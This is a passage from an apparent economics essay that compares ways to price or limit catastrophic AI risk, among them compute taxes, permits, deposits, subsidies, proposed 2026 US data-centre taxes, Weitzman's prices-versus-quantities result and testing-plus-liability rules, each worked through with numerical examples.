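Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing, and a compute tax would give every developer another reason to do so. According to Bornstein and Bedi, the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to American limits on chip exports by matching leading models at a fraction of the cost. A carbon tax is meant to make people burn less fuel, which reduces the harm, but an AI system that needs less computing can be just as dangerous.

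Suppose the government sets a rate per operation at which the system in the running example owes $16.5 billion, and then doesn't change the rate. The table shows what happens to an equally dangerous system at three assumed rates of algorithmic progress.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Tax after one year | Tax after three years | Time until the tax drops below the $10 billion profit | Rate needed after three years |
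|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | $8.25 billion | $2.1 billion | 9 months | 8 times the original |
| To a third | $5.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 5 to 6 months | 27 times the original |
| To a fifth | $3.3 billion | $0.1 billion | 4 months | 125 times the original |

Even in the slowest case, a rate fixed by law would stop working within a year. The law could instead raise the rate automatically, but one large increase each January would encourage developers to finish training in December. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, the rate could rise by about 10 percent a month. Officials would still have to keep measuring algorithmic progress by testing what different amounts of compute can achieve, and a tax on capability would require many of the same tests.

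The growth of training runs partly offsets this erosion. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train and run leading models doubles every six months. If the largest training runs grew that fast, the charge on them at a fixed rate would quadruple each year.

A fixed rate would keep charging the leaders while letting followers reach the same capability more cheaply. That matters little if the first developer creates most of the danger, but much more if the danger depends on how many people have access to a skill, such as designing a pathogen.

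### The tax in the running example

Without discounting, a direct tax on risk would be $16.5 billion, which would stop the $10 billion project unless the developer made the system safer. The table shows the tax if the extinction probability is ten times lower or higher, assuming the $200 million of testing halves both risks.

| Chance of extinction | Tax without testing | Tax with testing | Developer's best choice |
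|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $2.1 billion | $1.05 billion | Test, deploy and keep $8.75 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $16.5 billion | $8.25 billion | Test, deploy and keep $1.55 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $160.5 billion | $80.25 billion | Cancel |

A tenfold error can still reverse the deployment decision, but a much larger underestimate would leave the developer with an incentive to test. Even if the government ignored extinction, testing would cut the tax by $250 million, which is more than the testing costs. It is therefore easier to set a tax that makes a developer more careful than one that leads it to deploy only when it should.

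A government that wants revenue may set the tax too low. Avi-Yonah notes that an ideal regulatory tax raises no revenue, because it ends the behaviour it targets. If no testing were available, a tax of $16.5 billion would prevent the deployment and collect nothing, while a tax of $9 billion would collect $9 billion but allow a deployment that does $16.5 billion of expected harm.

### Tradable permits

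Under cap-and-trade, a government fixes the total amount of an activity, issues permits for that amount and lets companies trade them. Suppose five developers each want to train one large system, and expect profits of $4 billion, $7 billion, $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion. If the government auctions permits for two training runs, the two developers expecting the largest profits will buy them, at a price between $10 billion and $20 billion. Under a tax of $16.5 billion per run, the same two developers would train their systems. Permits and taxes give different results when the government is unsure of the profits.

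Governments often give carbon permits away so that companies don't move abroad. Bornstein and Bedi describe a method called grandfathering, which bases each company's permits on its past emissions:

A = γ × H

Here A is the company's allowance, H is its past emissions and γ is a number below 1. If the permits covered compute and γ were 0.9, a developer that used 10²⁷ operations last year would get permits for nine-tenths of that. Most of the permits would go to the developers that had done most to advance AI. A developer that expected the rule could also train more beforehand to raise its H.

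Another method, benchmarking, gives a company permits based on its current output and a standard for emissions per unit. This rewards a steelmaker that emits less carbon per tonne of steel. But an AI developer that gets more capability from each computing operation isn't necessarily safer.

Carbon permits can be traded freely because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. Ten medium training runs, however, may be much less dangerous than one run ten times as large. If one developer bought all the compute permits, total compute would stay the same while the danger increased. A developer could also buy permits just to keep them from rivals. The government would therefore need to limit the size of each run and the number of permits one company could hold. It would also have to lower the total compute allowed as algorithms improved.

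Existing permit proposals have aims other than preventing catastrophe. Bornstein and Bedi want cap-and-trade to save energy and help smaller companies compete, while Growiec and colleagues discuss state-issued permits for compute and robots as a way to share income from AI. The number of permits that best serves either aim might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

### Deposits before deployment

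Bornstein and Bedi also suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if their model had caused no safety problems. They compare this to bottle deposits. In Michigan, people returned 95 percent of bottles after the programme's first year.

If the developer lost its deposit only in a catastrophe, the deposit would have to be enormous, as in Tan's race model. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, even a $100 billion deposit has an expected cost of only $10 million.

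A deposit works better when its refund depends on something an inspector can check in advance. Suppose the government returns the deposit once an inspector has confirmed that the $200 million of testing was done. If inspectors always notice missing tests, any deposit above $200 million is enough. If they notice only half the time, the deposit has to exceed $400 million.

Competition raises the required deposit. If launching second would also cost the developer $500 million in lost profit, the deposit has to exceed $700 million even with perfect inspection. That is half the $1.4 billion that a charge based on risk would need. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) also finds an advantage in sanctions tied to a promise. In its model of an AI race, punishing developers that broke voluntary safety commitments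 improved the outcome in every scenario considered, whereas punishing all risk-taking could make society worse off.

A developer that keeps its promises gets the whole deposit back, so it pays nothing for the risk that remains. The government could charge for that risk by keeping the interest. At 5 percent a year, a $110 billion deposit held for three years would cost the developer about $16.5 billion.

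A developer that gets its deposit back only if nothing goes wrong also has a reason to hide problems. The government would need reports from people with no stake in the deposit, including cloud providers and victims.

### Paying everyone in advance

"Apocalypse insurance" would make a developer pay everyone it puts at risk before it takes the risk. This is more like buying permission than buying insurance. In the running example, the developer would owe each person $2 for the extinction risk, more than its profit of $1.25 per person, so it would cancel. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10 million, it would owe each person 20 cents, plus about 6 cents for the compensable catastrophe, and would keep about 99 cents per person.

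The developer faces the same cost as under a tax, but the money goes to the people at risk, wherever they live. A tax would go to one government, even though most of them might live elsewhere. But sending $2 to each of eight billion people could cost more than $2 a person.

Such a payment would also probably not amount to consent. If people could name their own price, one refusal could again block the deployment, and if officials set an average price, many people would get less than they would have demanded.

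Developers might offer a share of their future profits instead of cash. A share that people could sell for $2 today would be real compensation. A vague promise of great wealth after the technology succeeds would not be, because it would cost the developer nothing now and would be worthless if the catastrophe happened.

Somebody would still have to estimate the risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay fees based on estimates from experts, including the developers' own. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers. Each expert gives their own view and predicts what the others will say, and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted score higher. Answers can therefore be scored even when they concern events that nobody will be able to check. But the method can't correct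 a mistake that most of the experts share, because they would be reporting it honestly.

### Paying for safety work

A government could also pay developers to be careful. Such a subsidy can make a project safer, but it can't stop one that remains too dangerous. In the running example, testing costs the developer $200 million but saves it $50 million in expected liability, so a subsidy of just over $150 million would make it test. The tested deployment would then be worthwhile, since its profit would exceed its cost to society by $1.55 billion. But if the chance of extinction were 1 in 100,000, the developer would take the subsidy and still deploy a system with $80 billion in expected harm.

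Subsidies are more useful for research that helps all developers. Trout would spend part of the fees on such research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. To find a project's total funding, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The $600 million testing method would save each of ten developers $250 million, but none would pay for it alone. Under the matching scheme, if each gave $6 million, the total would be (10 × √6)² = $600 million, of which the government would pay $540 million. If only one developer gave $6 million, the government would add nothing.

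The formula therefore gives the most money to projects with wide support. A developer could exploit this by dividing its $6 million among ten subsidiaries, which would raise the project's funding to $60 million. To prevent this, the government would have to count the subsidiaries as one contributor.

### Taxes proposed by late 2026

None of the main AI taxes that American politicians have proposed is designed to price the risk of catastrophe. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on chips, electricity, emissions, data, tokens, revenue and layoffs, among others, but has no separate entry for catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen conclude that the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe are hard to measure in advance.

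| Measure | What it would tax or change | Stage | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's electricity tax | Electricity used by data centres | Approved by state lawmakers | Local effects of data centres |
| Senator Warren's tax | Energy used by data centres | Proposal | Help with electricity bills, sharing the gains from AI |
| Senator Sanders's wealth fund | Half the stock of large AI companies | Bill | Payments to the public |
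| Token tax | AI tokens | Bill | Jobs, construction and care |
| Senator Wyden's tax | Receipts from data centre services | Discussion draft | Revenue, smaller tax breaks |

Faivre and Cen describe the Virginia measure as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Warren wants bigger data centres to pay more. Such taxes can correct a real externality, but electricity use is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. At 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, a rate Bornstein and Bedi cite from earlier research, OpenAI would pay about $16 million a year on the electricity for users' prompts. That is about a thousandth of the $16.5 billion tax in the running example.

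*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a token tax that would fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads. The tax is mainly meant to raise revenue, so its sponsors need companies to keep selling tokens.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) explains that Sanders's bill would require AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year to give the government half their stock. In the running example, the developer's original owners would get $5 billion from the deployment instead of $10 billion, but would still gain by going ahead. They would also have no new reason to test, because their shares of the cost and the saving would both fall by half.

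The government could use its votes and board seats under the bill to demand testing. But as half-owner, it would lose $5 billion if it stopped the deployment.

At least part of Wyden's draft may have better prospects. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), which the law firm Akin wrote after the November elections, says Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. Akin thinks Congress is more likely to cut tax breaks for data centres than to pass the whole draft, because some Republicans also want to cut them. One such measure, which would stop AI data centres from deducting equipment costs early, could raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years.

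Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. To the extent that such breaks lower the cost of data centres, they encourage companies to build more computing power than they otherwise would, whether or not doing so is safe. Ending the breaks would remove a subsidy rather than charge for risk. That would be simpler than estimating the odds of a catastrophe, but it would raise costs for careful and careless developers alike.

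A tax can also help indirectly by paying for inspectors. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million in 2026 for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The $500 million charge for the compensable catastrophe in the running example would fund the center at that level for 50 years, if the law reserved the money for it. Faivre and Cen add that a special budget procedure lets the Senate pass tax bills by a simple majority, whereas opponents can block most safety rules unless 60 of the 100 senators support them.

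## Deciding when to set a limit instead of a price

A tax sets what a developer pays for an activity and lets it choose how much to do, while a limit sets how much developers may do, whatever that costs them. In the robot factory example, the government could reach the right output with either one because it knew the factory's costs. Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the dismal theorem, showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the two give different results when the government is unsure of those costs.

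### Where harm rises steeply

Suppose inspectors and network defenders can keep up with ten powerful new AI systems a year. Each of the first ten releases causes $2 billion of expected harm, and each further one causes $30 billion. The government expects the first release to earn $19 billion and each later one to earn $1 billion less than the one before. Every release will earn $4 billion more than expected in a good year and $4 billion less in a bad year, and the two are equally likely.

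Ten releases is the right number in both good and bad years, so a cap of ten causes no loss. A tax of $9.5 billion per release would produce ten at average profits, but 14 in a good year and six in a bad one. The four extra releases in the good year earn $46 billion and do $120 billion of harm, a net loss of $74 billion. The four missing ones in the bad year would have earned $30 billion and done $8 billion of harm, so losing them forgoes $22 billion. The average loss is $48 billion. The best single tax rate, about $13.5 billion, still loses $30 billion on average, because it allows only two releases in a bad year.

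The result reverses if every release does the same harm.

| Harm from each release | Right number in a good or bad year | Average loss, cap of ten | Average loss, best tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion up to the tenth, then $30 billion | 10 or 10 | $0 | $30 billion |
| Always $9.5 billion | 14 or 6 | $8 billion | $0 |

When profits and harm both change along straight lines, Weitzman's formula gives the advantage of a tax over a limit:

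σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

Here c is how much less each release earns than the one before, b is how much more harm it does, and σ² is the variance of profits. In the second row of the table, c is 1, b is 0 and σ² is 16, so the tax is better by $8 billion. If each release did $3 billion more harm than the last, the limit would be better by $16 billion.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula. If defenders could really cope with only eight releases, the cap of ten would lose $39 billion on average and the $13.5 billion tax $41 billion. So the huge disagreement over the odds of an AI disaster isn't by itself a reason to prefer a limit.

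For AI, the result favours a limit if danger jumps at a level of capability that officials can recognize, and if a small error in the tax would change developers' plans a lot. It favours a tax if each system adds about the same risk and officials know little about what developers earn or what safety costs them. In the running example, a government that couldn't tell whether the deployment would earn $10 billion or $30 billion could charge $16.5 billion and get the right decision either way. A ban would lose $13.5 billion if the true figure were $30 billion.

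A government can also combine a limit with a price. A tax of $2 billion on each of the first ten releases and $30 billion on each later one would do as well as the cap. This doesn't contradict Weitzman's comparison, which covers only taxes with a single rate.

### Learning before adopting

A limit can also buy time to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. It is worth adopting in a sector when:

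αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output today, where Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it strikes if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't return to the old technology. The bracket adds up the output and damage at stake in all later years, using the discount rate ρ, the two growth rates g_O and g_N, and the damage δ.

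Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more sectors should adopt the new technology. The table applies the formula to invented figures. The new technology starts out 10 percent better than the old one, which improves by 1 percent a year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. If a disaster is coming, it has a 10 percent chance of striking each year, and half the adopters can't switch back. Yearly damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to 20 times their output.

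| Years without disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, if the new technology improves 3% a year | If it improves 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| 20 | 3% | 24% | 15% |
| 30 | 1% | 84% | 53% |

The last column shows the paper's surprising result that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total, so a few years of delay matter less.

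These results assume that damage grows in step with capability and, in the main case, exceeds the benefits once disaster strikes. They also assume that people learn about the risk by waiting, however few sectors use the technology. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that faster adoption may be better if people learn mainly by using the technology and can stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman also measure damage in lost output, which fits a compensable catastrophe better than extinction. A decade without a disaster would be poor evidence about the safety of a system that behaves well until it can do serious damage.

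A single rule for all sectors falls short in this model because the sectors that would profit most from AI aren't always the ones where it is safest. Suppose AI in customer service would earn firms $1 billion and cause others $100 million of expected harm, while AI on social media would earn $3 billion and cause $10 billion of harm through disinformation. Any uniform tax high enough to stop the social media use would also stop the customer service use. Separate taxes of $100 million on customer service and $10 billion on social media would stop only the social media use.

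If the government can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman would prohibit the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. In the example, that means keeping it off social media until the expected harm falls below $3 billion. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the best policy in the model as a tax on machine learning combined with such restrictions. But sector rules wouldn't cover harm done during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

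### Why testing and liability may need each other

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version of the Guerreiro paper, considers a developer that decides how novel a system to build, whether to test it on a small group, and whether to release it to everyone. Its main result, which differs from the later version's, is that neither approval nor testing is enough alone.

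Approval fails because it doesn't reward a safer design. Suppose one design would earn $9 billion and do $1 billion of harm, and another would earn $10 billion and do $8 billion. A regulator that approves anything with more benefit than harm would pass both. Without liability, the developer builds the second, and society gains $2 billion instead of $8 billion. Compulsory testing alone fails because a developer can learn that its system is harmful and sell it anyway.

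Liability would solve both problems if developers could always pay, but in the model they can lose at most their revenue. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion and has a 90 percent chance of doing $2 billion of harm and a 10 percent chance of doing $200 billion. The expected harm is $21.8 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $2.8 billion, so it releases the system untested.

If the law requires a test before release, the developer learns which system it has. It then releases the $2 billion system and pays for the harm, but withdraws the $200 billion system because the damages would take all its revenue and it would suffer some of the harm itself. Testing and liability together therefore give nearly the best result, even when liability is limited. The remaining drawback is that testing delays systems that were safe enough to release at once, but this drawback is small if the test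 is short.

This combination works only if a test on a tiny group reveals the harm completely and the developer can still withdraw the system. If a 5 percent chance of the $200 billion outcome remained after the test, the expected harm would be $11.9 billion, the expected payment would be $2.4 billion, and the developer would release the system. A test is even less useful against the 1 in 10,000 catastrophe in the running example, because the system would almost certainly pass.

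The 2026 version drops the choice of design and instead assumes that developers are more optimistic than the regulator, and that the regulator can't see how optimistic they are. A developer that puts the expected harm in the running example at $1.65 billion instead of $16.5 billion would deploy even if it were liable for every dollar of harm.

A tax collected beforehand uses the regulator's estimate instead, but it is a poor way to control the size of a test. In the model, testing on a quarter of the users needed for a conclusive test might give half the chance of learning anything. A developer that sees twice as much benefit from testing, relative to its cost, would test on four times as many people. A single tax rate can't correct for these differences, but a cap on the number of test users can, because every developer wants to test on at least that many. The regulator then uses the results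 to decide whether to approve or withdraw the system.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that this two-stage rule gives the best possible outcome as judged by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, it blocks useful systems. They also find that when nobody can reverse a release, testing serves no purpose and the best rule is to allow or forbid the release outright. Releasing an open-weight model is close to irreversible.

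The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because approval corrects an optimistic developer's decision to release, while liability gives the developer a reason to choose a safer design. A government facing both problems would want approval and liability together, though neither version tests that combination with both disagreement and design choices present.

Developers sometimes set limits on themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example of testing before wider deployment.

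### Which existing rules are limits

Guerreiro and colleagues say that Europe relies on limits and the United States on liability. That is broadly right, but in both places most rules aimed at the largest models mainly produce information.

| Rule | What it does | Limit or information |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act, banned uses | Forbids certain applications | Limit |
| AI Act, regulatory sandboxes | Let developers test under supervision | Information, unless release depends on the result |
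| AI Act, power to withdraw a model | Lets the European Commission order a model off the market | Limit, if the Commission uses it |
| Compute thresholds: 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Decide which models face extra duties | Neither |
| Incident reports in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York | Tell officials what went wrong | Information |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Commits six companies to internal controls and an outside auditor | Information at most |

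A developer may train a model far above a compute threshold if it meets the duties that apply above it, so the threshold is not a cap. The White House accord is weaker still because it is voluntary. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

A charge based on risk still requires information about that risk. In the running example, an auditor's report that halved the tax would save the developer far more than the testing costs, so a government that based a tax on such reports shouldn't let the developer choose its own auditor.

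### When a developer moves abroad

The earlier Guerreiro paper concludes that countries can regulate separately if each system causes harm only in its own country, but generally need to cooperate if the harm crosses borders. The running example, leaving out lawsuits, shows why. Suppose one country charges the full $16.5 billion, or $8.25 billion after testing, another charges nothing, and moving costs $3 billion.

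| Developer's choice | Developer keeps | Gain or loss to the world |
|---|---|---|
| No charge anywhere, deploys untested | $10 billion | −$6.5 billion |
| Stays, tests and pays | $1.55 billion | $1.55 billion |
| Moves and deploys untested | $7 billion | −$9.5 billion |

The developer moves abroad, and the charge leaves the world $3 billion worse off than no charge. A charge at one-third of the full rate would work better, because the developer would stay, test and keep $7.05 billion, slightly more than it could earn abroad.

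A rule that only required testing would make this kind of leakage even less likely, because staying would cost the developer just $200 million and leave it $9.8 billion. The limit has this advantage over a tax because the developer doesn't pay for the risk that remains after testing. But that also means the rule wouldn't stop a deployment that was still too dangerous.

A large country can also apply its charge to any system sold to its residents, wherever the developer is based. If those customers provided 60 percent of the developer's profit, it would keep $1.55 billion by staying but only $1 billion by moving away and giving them up, so it would stay. If they provided only half, it would leave. The threat of losing market access also does little to restrain a government that wants the system for itself. *Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann 2023), a research agenda, lists how to enforce rules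 on countries that don't believe in the danger as an open question.

### Agreements among developers to slow down

If governments won't set a limit, developers might agree on one. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, Miller suggests letting AI firms collude in order to slow innovation. Economists usually oppose collusion because it raises prices and reduces innovation. Miller concedes that the firms could become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world.

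A commenter objects that each firm would have a strong incentive to cheat. In the earlier example, either of the two developers could gain $450 million by skipping the tests, so an agreement to test would hold only if cheating could be detected and the penalty were more than $450 million.

Antitrust law makes such a penalty hard to arrange. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a court won't enforce an illegal contract. An exemption could let the developers sign a binding agreement, but they might also use it to raise prices. If testing reduced only the risk of the compensable catastrophe, the two developers' tests would give society a net gain of $100 million, and a modest restriction on sales could cancel that gain. If the tests also halved the extinction risk, the gain would be $16.1 billion and the case for an exemption would be much stronger.

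A narrow antitrust exemption could let firms agree on testing and release dates, but not prices, with a regulator present at their meetings. Such an agreement still wouldn't bind a newcomer or a foreign rival. Where a government can act, it would do better to require the testing by law, since a law also binds firms that refuse to join an agreement.

A developer can also unilaterally promise to stop competing. Siegmann cites OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself when a rival qualified, at the moment when it had the most to lose by conceding.

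### The case against limits

The most obvious drawback of a limit is that it prevents benefits. If the government banned the running example's deployment and the true chance of extinction were 1 in 10 million, society would lose $7.9 billion, plus any benefits to outsiders. Officials are unlikely to foresee all those benefits. EIG's *AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, describes how Percy Spencer got the idea for the microwave oven when a chocolate bar melted near a magnetron he was working beside. Unpredictable uses can also be harmful, so this is a better argument against fixed lists of permitted uses than against testing.

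Limits can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. The $200 million cost of testing is 2 percent of a $10 billion profit but two-thirds of a $300 million profit. A government could exempt small developers, but better algorithms may let them build dangerous systems too. The government could instead subsidize their tests.

Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant firms may capture the regulator, shaping its rules to suit themselves. A cap gives them a good reason to try, because it makes permission to release a system valuable. In the ten-release example, each permit would be worth nearly $10 billion at average profits, and companies that received one free would want to keep newcomers out. Auctioning the permits would give that money to the public, though companies could still lobby over how many to issue.

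A broader objection is that markets and democracies usually adapt. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib compare people who predict disaster from AI with Karl Marx, who correctly saw harmful forces in early industry but didn't foresee the welfare state. They argue that most externalities are local and that AI could make bargaining cheaper and harm easier to measure. Democracies can also correct mistakes by voting out the governments that made them.

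This is a good reason to keep limits temporary and open to challenge. The argument is less convincing for extinction, which isn't local and which no later election could correct. Goldstein and Salib also accept some government action, since they count liability and Pigouvian taxes among the tools a market economy should use. A testing rule passed by an elected legislature would fit their view too, especially if it expired unless legislators renewed it.
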